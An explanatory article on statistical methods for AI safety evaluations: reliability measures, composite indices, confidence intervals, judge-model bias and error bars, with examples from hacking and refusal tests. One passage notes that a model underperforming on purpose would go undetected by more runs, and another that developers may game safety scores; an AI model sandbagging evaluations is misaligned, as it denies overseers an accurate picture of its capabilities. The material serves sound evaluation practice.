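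Using pass@k assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. *τ-bench* associates pass@k with tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can check an answer. Someone who asks for a dangerous recipe ten times and gets one correct version may not know which version is correct. Pass@k would then overstate the danger, and the mean success rate might be a more accurate measure.

A safeguard has to work every time, so its summary number should be pass^k, the chance that it works on all k attempts at the same request. A model report could give "99% refusals" for two different safeguards. If a model refuses each dangerous request 99% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the failures instead come from 1% of requests that always get through, pass^100 is 99%, and the developer has a short list of requests to fix.

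The gap between the measures is large for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second on that measure, at 46.9%, but fifth on mean success. A ranking by average success can therefore differ from a ranking by reliability. The tasks were office workflows, so the results don't show how reliable the models' safeguards are.

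*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) is closer to a safeguard test, since it examines whether agents doing multi-stage analysis show restraint as well as skill. Its cases are labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "divert" cases, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best had 0.111. On the "stop" cases, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it never got a case right on one attempt and wrong on another.

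A reader also has to check how an evaluator calculated pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. The paper uses a plug-in estimate, which presumably raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs would then score 36% instead of zero.

The similar notation for pass@k and pass^k causes mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had 61% mean success in one part of *τ-bench* but only 25% over eight runs. It labels the second figure "pass@8", but pass@8 can't be lower than mean success, so the figure must be pass^8. In a safety report, "success in at least one of eight runs" or "success in all eight" would be harder to misread.

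Pass^k is still an average over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how reliability changes on individual tasks, so a new model could become reliable on some and unreliable on others while the average stays the same. The paper instead compares repeated runs task by task. These methods require more runs, and *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that repeating complex tasks can be expensive.

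### When the total reverses every part

One model can score higher than another in every group and still have a lower average across the groups. In this invented example, a developer tests an old and a new model on everyday requests and on adversarial requests, which users wrote to get around the safeguards.

| Requests | Old model, unsafe responses | New model, unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 5 of 500 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
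| Adversarial | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Total | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

The new model is worse on both kinds of request, but its overall rate is less than half the old model's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the new model faced far fewer adversarial requests.

A developer could produce this result by accident. The test set might change between releases, or the software might drop runs that crash, and adversarial runs might crash more often. Giving each group the same weight for both models fixes the problem. With equal weights, the old model's rate is still 10.5% and the new model's is 16%. The reversal can't occur if both models attempt the same items the same number of times and the evaluator keeps every run.

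### Averages and win rates across benchmarks

Combining different benchmarks is harder, because nobody can say how many points on a hacking test equal one point on an honesty test. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) describes a continuing debate over whether averaging is appropriate, since averaging treats all scores as the same kind of quantity.

In a plain average, the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores affect the ranking most. If refusal rates run from 98% to 100% and hacking scores from 10% to 80%, the ranking depends almost entirely on the hacking test, even though both tests have the same weight.

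Ranks avoid this problem because they use only the order of the models on each benchmark. A common version is the win rate, which is how often a model beats the others in pairings across all tasks. But ranks discard the size of a difference, so a loss by 99.8% to 99.9% counts as much as a loss by 50% to 99.9%. A model's rank can also depend on which other models are compared.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) illustrate this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* with three models and nine tasks, then add a fourth model. The order of the first three stays the same on every task.

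| Tasks | Order with three models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, Models 1 and 2 tie at 10 wins each. Adding a fourth model puts Model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16, although neither leading model has changed. This happens because the fourth model loses to Model 2 on all nine tasks but to Model 1 on only six. (The paper prints 17 for Model 1, but its own orderings give 16.)

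Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, also applies to benchmarks if tasks are treated as voters and models as candidates. When the tasks may rank three or more models in any order, no method based on ranks can always satisfy three reasonable conditions: no single task determines the result, a model that wins on every task also wins overall, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the others.

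### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how bad the problem is in practice, and it doesn't apply to averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured how much changes that shouldn't matter could alter a benchmark's ranking. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates.

For the averages, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This brings the models' scores on the task closer together but should not change their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. A program then searched for the pattern of random answers that changed the overall ranking most. For the win rates, the program took the top fifth of models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would change the order within that top fifth.

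Benchmark rankings were less stable when the tasks disagreed more about which models were better. The tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, mostly agree, and the search reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. It reversed 54% in OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 across benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that use win rates. Two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, may have strengthened the pattern.

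A program searched for these worst cases, and in some tasks it could randomize nearly all the answers. Ordinary changes would reverse fewer pairs. But when the program could randomize at most half the answers in each task, it still reversed 13% of the pairs in OpenLLM.

The trade-off matters for safety because a useful set of safety tests is diverse. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) concludes that safety is "inherently multidimensional" and depends on the language, the medium and the way evaluators test it. If models rank differently on different tests, their overall ranking depends on the weights the evaluator chose.

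Later work has built on this analysis. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) is a software package that measures both properties and includes a regularly updated comparison of benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training a model on benchmark data as manipulating the vote, and models how hard a ranking is to rig by giving each dataset a price. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions that remove the impossibility. One classic condition is that the models can be placed along a single line so that each task has a best spot, and models do worse on that task the further they are from it. The paper illustrates such a pattern in one well-known set of knowledge tests.

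### Fitted indices

Averages and win rates both have trouble when models have taken different tests. A fitted index avoids this by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale maintained by the research organization Epoch AI. A standard model of this kind is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

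C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The software finds the values that best match all the known scores.

Suppose a is 1, and a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The formula puts the hard benchmark's difficulty 2 units above the easy one's. A second model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 50% must then be 2 units less capable than the first. A chain of overlapping results can therefore connect models that never took the same benchmark, including models released years apart.

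The method assumes that one quantity explains most of the differences between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) offers some support. The single combination of scores that best separated 16 AI systems explained 67% of the variation across benchmarks but only 32% across individual tasks. One number can therefore summarize general capability fairly well but is a poor guide to what a system will do on a particular task. There is less reason to expect a single scale for safety, since a model can become better at refusing weapons questions while becoming worse at telling the truth.

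### How a new version moves a score

The evaluator behind an index also has to update it, and each update can change the results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index on August 6. When GPT-6 Astra appeared on September 3, it scored 61 points on that version, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis comments quoted by Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Version 4.3 followed on September 7.

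| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The tests had become harder, so a reader who compared the headline scores might wrongly think that Astra had become worse. Astra also moved from a tie with Sol to a tie with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis put Astra 4 points above Sol on version 4.2, which lasted three days, and 6 points above Sol on version 4.3.

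The changes show how much a ranking can depend on the tests behind it, though the company had good reasons for making them. It removed a science test on which models had reached the ceiling, added more realistic work and gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. Artificial Analysis's version history lists nine versions in 2026, from 4.0 to 5.0.1. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who maintains a public gallery of models, keeps version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores in separate fields and doesn't substitute one for the other. Any report that cites an index should print the version number, and any comparison should use a single version.

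The 6-point lead over Sol also combines very different changes. In component results from Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit ignorance) was 51%, against 92% for Sol. That component has a weight of 5%, so it adds about 2 points to the lead. Astra also scored 19 points higher on a test of work in a computer terminal, which has a weight of 10% and adds about another 2. Astra did worse than Sol on a set of office tasks, and the total doesn't show that either.

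The scoring method within a component matters as much as the weights. Artificial Analysis scores business workflows by the share of objectives completed, and a model that breaks a rule gets zero for that workflow. Astra scored 68.5%, but in the same runs it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of workflows. The zero stops a model from making up for a violation with good work on the same task. But a model that fails every objective without breaking a rule also gets zero, so a safety reviewer would need the number of violations separately.

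### The case for one number

Despite these faults, a single number is useful because it lets a reviewer compare dozens of models or follow one developer's models over several years. It is also quick to read, which matters when a committee has to decide in an afternoon.

Accountability may be the best argument for choosing one statistic in advance. Six statistics for Models A and B gave three different verdicts, so a developer free to choose afterwards could truthfully report whichever verdict suited it. If a policy says in advance that the company will not release a model that scores 7 or more in over 1% of runs, outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise, whereas a promise to consider a broad range of evidence is much harder to check.

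The same commitment gives developers a target. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that benchmarks both measure the AI field and govern it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that researchers know much more about raising scores than about building meaningful tests. Developers will work just as hard to raise a safety score that determines releases, and keeping test questions private only partly protects the score.

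A threshold rate for one dangerous behaviour can provide accountability without a composite score, and its meaning is clear. An average over many behaviours is harder to defend because a good result on one can cancel out a bad result on another. Setting a separate limit for each behaviour prevents this when a policy has to cover several.

Composite safety scores are nevertheless starting to appear. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A plain average of those two rates could hide large differences in safety. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 81% of harmless ones would average 90%, and so would a model that refuses 81% and answers 99%, even though the second model complies with 19 times as many harmful requests.

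Readers can reweight such an index themselves if the evaluator publishes its component scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses benchmarks that let users choose their own weights. In the example above, the first model ranks higher if refusals get more than half the weight, and the second ranks higher if they get less. If several reasonable sets of weights give the same order, reviewers can rely on the ranking. If the order changes, they have to decide which behaviour matters more.

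## How uncertain is a reported score?

Changing the weights in an index can reverse the order of two models. Chance can also reverse their order, even on a single test, because the developer could have obtained a different score from the same model. This uncertainty has four main sources.

| Source | What could have been different | How an evaluator can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The test could have contained other items of the same kind | Compare the scores of different items |
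| Runs | The model could have answered the same item differently | Run each item several times |
| Judge | The judge model could have scored a transcript wrongly | Have people score a random sample of transcripts |
| Set-up | The evaluator could have used another prompt, other tools or a larger computing budget | Repeat the evaluation with another set-up |

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a research review, also lists randomness in the test environment and differences in computer hardware as sources of uncertainty. The usual formulas account for variation between test items and between runs, but estimating the uncertainty from judge error and set-up takes extra work.

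### The standard error

The standard error is the estimated typical error of a mean that comes from having a limited sample. For n independent items with scores s₁ to sₙ and mean s̄, it is

SE = √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / √n

If each of n items is scored 0 or 1 and a share p of them passed, the standard error is almost exactly √[p(1 − p) / n]. A model that passes 140 of 200 items has a success rate of 70% and a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from about 64% to 76%. Because n is under a square root, an evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the width of the interval.

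If each item has several runs, the evaluator should first average the runs of each item, then apply the formula to those averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against pooling all the runs as if each were a separate item. With ten runs of 200 items, pooling would set n to 2,000, and the standard error could be less than a third of its correct size.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

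Evaluators often don't say what their interval is meant to contain. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two possibilities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items that might have been in the test.

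The estimates of the two are usually similar, but the intervals are not. Benchmark accuracy treats the items as fixed, so only the runs can vary. Generalized accuracy also has to allow for the choice of items. With n items and K runs of each, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √[(R / K) / n]

generalized accuracy: √[(I + R / K) / n]

R is the average variance between runs of the same item, and I is the variance between the items' true success rates. In one of Miller's examples, the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so I is 1/12 and R is 1/6. A test of 200 such items would have these 95% margins.

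| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±4.0 points |

Extra runs can make the benchmark margin as small as the evaluator likes, but the generalized margin stays at about 4 points unless the evaluator adds more items.

NIST notes that the ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on one measure but not the other.

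A safety reviewer usually wants generalized accuracy, because an attacker won't stick to the 200 requests in the developer's test. Benchmark accuracy suits a fixed list, such as when a developer checks that it has blocked 50 requests that got past an earlier model's safeguards. Generalized accuracy assumes that the test items resemble a random draw from a larger population. Test writers seldom draw items at random, so that population is partly imaginary.

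Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. A simple version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = model's ability + item's easiness

where p is the chance that the model passes the item. The software treats the easiness values as draws from a bell curve and estimates how spread out they are, as well as each model's ability.

The researchers tested this on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. The mixed model also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the tested models, and the question writers' difficulty labels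 were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. These estimates can help an evaluator spot faulty questions.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. NIST says that mixed models perform well when they are well specified, and that they offer some ways to check the specification. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the intervals could be too narrow, so a cautious evaluator would report the simpler interval as well.

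### Items that come in groups

The standard formula assumes independent items, but many tests contain groups of related ones. An evaluator might think of 20 dangerous requests and write ten versions of each. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the other nine, so the 200 items provide much less information than 200 unrelated requests would.

Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

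SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum runs over every pair of different items in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. When the scores of items in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

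Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes the same mathematics questions in different languages. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that clustered standard errors, which account for such groups of related questions, can be over three times as large as ordinary ones on popular tests. It warns that ignoring the groups can lead researchers to find differences between models that don't exist. The correction can also be small, as the ratio for RACE-H shows, and its size is unknown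 until someone calculates it.

A rougher formula helps with planning. If each group has m items and the correlation between scores in the same group is ρ, the standard error is about √[1 + (m − 1)ρ] times what it would be if the items were independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked predictions of this kind on real results. One test used mathematics problems made from templates, each giving many versions of one problem, and the correlation within a template was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard error should therefore be about 2.8 times as large as for 100 independent problems, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

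When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, about 3.5 times as much. The rough formula predicted a smaller increase because it ignores that Qiu drew the templates from a limited pool without repeats. This made the scores from 100 templates steadier than the formula predicts. A fuller formula that allows for this predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the ratio on problems Qiu had not used for the prediction was 3.52. The ordinary 95% intervals hardly changed in width, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

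Clustering methods work poorly when there are very few groups. With ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, still short of 95%. Qiu also examined programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 software projects. With 40 tasks from only two projects, resampling whole projects gave 53% coverage. With one project it gave 0%, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for average success on tests with few groups. The same correction was inadequate when the measure was success in at least one of 16 runs, where coverage was as low as 76%.

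### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose Model X passes 140 of 200 items and Model Y passes 150 of the same 200.

| | Y passes | Y fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X passes | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| X fails | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Y is ahead by 5 points. An evaluator who has only the two totals must combine the two standard errors, 3.2 and 3.1 points:

√(3.2² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.5 points

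The 95% margin is therefore ±8.7 points. The interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 13.7, so X could easily be the better model.

This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they agreed on 180 items, which say nothing about which model is better. A paired analysis works with the difference on each item, which is +1 on 15 items, −1 on five and 0 on the rest. The standard error of the average difference is

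√{[15/200 + 5/200 − (10/200)²] / 200} ≈ 2.2 points

The margin falls to ±4.3 points, giving an interval of 0.7 to 9.3, so Y's lead is barely statistically significant. The lead is also significant under an exact test. If each of the 20 disagreements were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time.

Pairing narrows the margin because models tend to get the same items wrong. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions in popular tests. The correlation between X and Y is 0.76, so pairing helps more here than in most comparisons. With the same totals and a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be ±6.2 points, and Y's lead could be due to chance.

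A paired analysis requires both models' results on each item, or at least the number of items that each model passed and the other failed, so a reader can't do one from two published averages.

### Noise from items and noise from runs

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much of the uncertainty in such comparisons comes from the questions and how much from the runs. He applied the paired analysis to every pair of models on many tests, using millions of results on individual questions.

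When two models take the same test, variation between runs usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of items does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. For two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from items was about a sixth of that from runs. Giving both models the same items removes most of the effect of difficult items, but each model's answers still vary between runs.

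Averaging several runs per item can make a comparison much more sensitive. HumanEval is a test of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator ran each problem once and did not pair the two models' results by problem, the models would need to differ by about 12 points for a significant result. Either pairing the results or averaging many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

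Wang also found that in comparisons with one run per item, the paired standard error of the difference is roughly the standard error of one model's score. This rule of thumb gives a margin of about ±6.3 points for Models X and Y, close to the figure for a correlation of 0.5. A reviewer who has only published averages can use it to judge whether a small lead is likely to reflect a real difference between the models.

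The results all came from tests with correct and incorrect answers, so they may not hold for judge ratings of behaviour. Whether runs or items contribute more noise also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On one coding test, runs contributed more at a temperature of 0.8 and items contributed more at 0.2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items. A reviewer needs to know how the model behaves at the temperature its users will get.

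Wang's distinction also applies to charts of a model's scores during training. Every checkpoint is tested on the same items, so fluctuations in the line show noise from runs but not noise from items. Even a very steady line can be several points away from the score that another set of items would have given.

### Small evaluations

The 1.96 in the usual interval comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items.

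The usual interval fails most clearly when every run succeeds or every run fails. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's simulated network in all 12 runs, so p was 1 and the standard error was √(1 × 0 / 12), or zero. The interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 12 successes don't prove that the model never fails.

Safety evaluations often produce rates near 0% or 100%, so the problem can affect larger tests too. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of runs and an evaluator makes 100 independent runs. The evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour, in which case the interval has no width and misses the true rate, so the supposed 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

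Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The usual confidence intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have, especially on the smallest tests. So did bootstrap intervals, because they come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, and a small sample can't reveal much about results it doesn't contain.

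Two alternatives did well. One is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's interval contains the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the standard error calculated separately for each candidate rate. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when every run has the same result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the interval is 76% to 100%.

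The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and updates that belief with the results. Bowyer and colleagues found that this approach extends more easily to grouped items. In their simulations of grouped data, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small tests.

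Wang accepts the warning but thinks that with 100 items the errors matter only for scores near 0% or 100%. For middling scores on tests with hundreds of items, the two methods give nearly the same interval. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, there is little reason not to use it for every pass rate.

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how uncertain a score from ten runs can be. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint.

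| Checkpoint | Complete attacks | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The success rate doubled, but if the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). This doesn't show that they were equally capable, and the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint's true rate is higher. The newer checkpoint also solved a second simulated network that the earlier one had not, which is further evidence that it is more capable.

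To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, UK AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before running a test. If attacks are long and expensive, the evaluator may not be able to run enough attempts for a conclusive comparison, and it is better to know this in advance.

These intervals cover only variation between runs, because all 20 attempts were on the same network. In NIST's terms, they measure uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, for a benchmark with one item. They don't measure how the success rate would differ on another company's network.

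### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model gives no dangerous response in 200 independent trials. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. With a rate of r, the chance of no failures is (1 − r)²⁰⁰, so the highest rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 1.5%. A quick version, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials. (The 1.5% is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval would be 1.9%.)

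| Trials with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The upper limit is more useful to a reviewer than the observed zero, because a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 dangerous responses to a million similar requests.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 200 trials were ten runs each of 20 requests, and the model always treated a request the same way, they would count as only 20 trials and the limit would be about 14%. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker who searches for a weakness isn't drawing requests at random and may find one much sooner.

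### Errors by the judge model

An interval calculated from a judge model's scores measures only the uncertainty that comes from scoring a limited number of transcripts. If the judge tends to miss a kind of dangerous behaviour, scoring more transcripts will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that when researchers treat raw judge scores as human scores, statistical tests too often detect differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because a precise judge's scores contain little noise, so a test can easily pick up a slight bias, such as one towards longer answers, as a difference between models.

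A judge can be biased even if its scores correlate well with people's, which is the evidence developers commonly use to defend it. Gupta and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.86 for their judge, but rank correlation measures only how closely the judge's ordering of transcripts matches people's. A judge that rated every transcript two points too high would still have a perfect rank correlation, and it would put many harmless transcripts over a threshold of 7.

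Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all transcripts + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled ones

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 2,000 transcripts as dangerous. People then label another 200 randomly chosen transcripts, and the judge flags 5% of those too.

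| 200 labelled transcripts | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| People find danger | 8 | 6 |
| People find no danger | 2 | 184 |

People found 14 dangerous transcripts and the judge flagged 10, so the judge's rate is 2 points too low. The corrected rate is 7%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 5.0% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 7.0% | ±3.5 points |
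| Judge with correction | 7.0% | ±2.9 points |

The interval from the judge alone is the narrowest, but it ends at 6% and excludes the corrected estimate. The corrected margin is wider because it includes the uncertainty about the judge's bias, which is estimated from only 200 labels. It is still narrower than the margin from human labels alone, so using the judge reduces the uncertainty.

A poor judge contributes very little. Arawjo suggests that the squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4 for the correction to be worthwhile, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. His software does not report statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also presents a method for correcting a judge's bias and reporting the uncertainty. Neither approach corrects a mistake that the judge shares with the people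 who provide the labels.

### The test set-up

Set-up choices can change a score by more than the width of its interval. To keep results comparable over time, UK AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the model only simple tools. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

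UK AISI draws an uncertainty band around each result by resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times. The band doesn't include the effect of the token limit, because every run had the same limit. In the network test, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. The 30% success rate in April is therefore an estimate of what the model can do within that limit, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens might do better.

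An evaluator can measure this uncertainty by varying the set-up. Wang points out that changes in prompt format or in how software extracts the answer can be treated as another source of noise if the evaluator tries several versions. For a dangerous capability, averaging over set-ups may be the wrong approach, because an attacker will choose the best one. Reporting the score for each set-up and identifying the strongest is more useful.

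### What no interval covers

Even an interval that accounted for variation in items, runs, judge and set-up would describe only the score on this kind of test, not whether the test measures what the reviewer cares about. *AI Measurement Science* argues that people often design benchmarks without a formal notion of validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Running the same attack a thousand times would shrink the interval to a few points but wouldn't answer that question. More runs also wouldn't reveal that a model was underperforming on purpose if it did so every time.

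The second simulated network, Cooling Tower, was meant to test attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. The April checkpoint never completed it. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failures revealed little about its skill with industrial controls, though a reviewer might have taken them as evidence that it was bad at such attacks. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

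## How should uncertainty be drawn?

Charts usually show the uncertainty of a score as an error bar, a line that extends on either side of the score. The line can stand for several different quantities, and even readers with statistical training often mistake one for another.

### What an error bar can mean

*Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux) separates descriptive bars from inferential ones. A descriptive bar shows how widely individual results vary, and usually extends one standard deviation each way (roughly the typical distance of a result from the mean). An inferential bar shows how precisely the evaluator has estimated the mean, and covers either one standard error each way or a confidence interval.

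Here are the possible bars for Models A and B, whose 200 ratings each average 2.0.

| Bar | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each way | 1.93 to 2.07 | 1.81 to 2.19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.86 to 2.14 | 1.63 to 2.37 |
| One standard deviation each way | 1.0 to 3.0 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| Lowest to highest rating | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 |

Model B's confidence interval is a short line around 2.0, a rating that none of its responses received. Few readers would guess from it that 25 responses scored 9. The interval is correct, since another 200 runs would probably also average close to 2.0. A reader who knew the number of runs could multiply the standard error by √200 to get a standard deviation of 2.65, then infer that some ratings must be high because none can be below 1. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), though, in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers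 About Treatment Effects*, expected this conversion to be difficult even for sophisticated readers.

The standard deviation also describes these ratings poorly. Model B's bar starts below the lowest possible score and ends at 4.7, far short of the 9s. A bar of 1.96 standard deviations either way would cover 95% of the results if they followed a bell curve, but here it runs from −3.2 to 7.2 and still misses the 9s. A bar drawn between two percentiles works better for lopsided ratings. From the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, Model B's bar runs from 1 to 9 and Model A's from 1 to 3. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation adds no information because it can be calculated from the pass rate. It can also produce impossible values, since the bar for a 5% pass rate would run from −17% to 27%.

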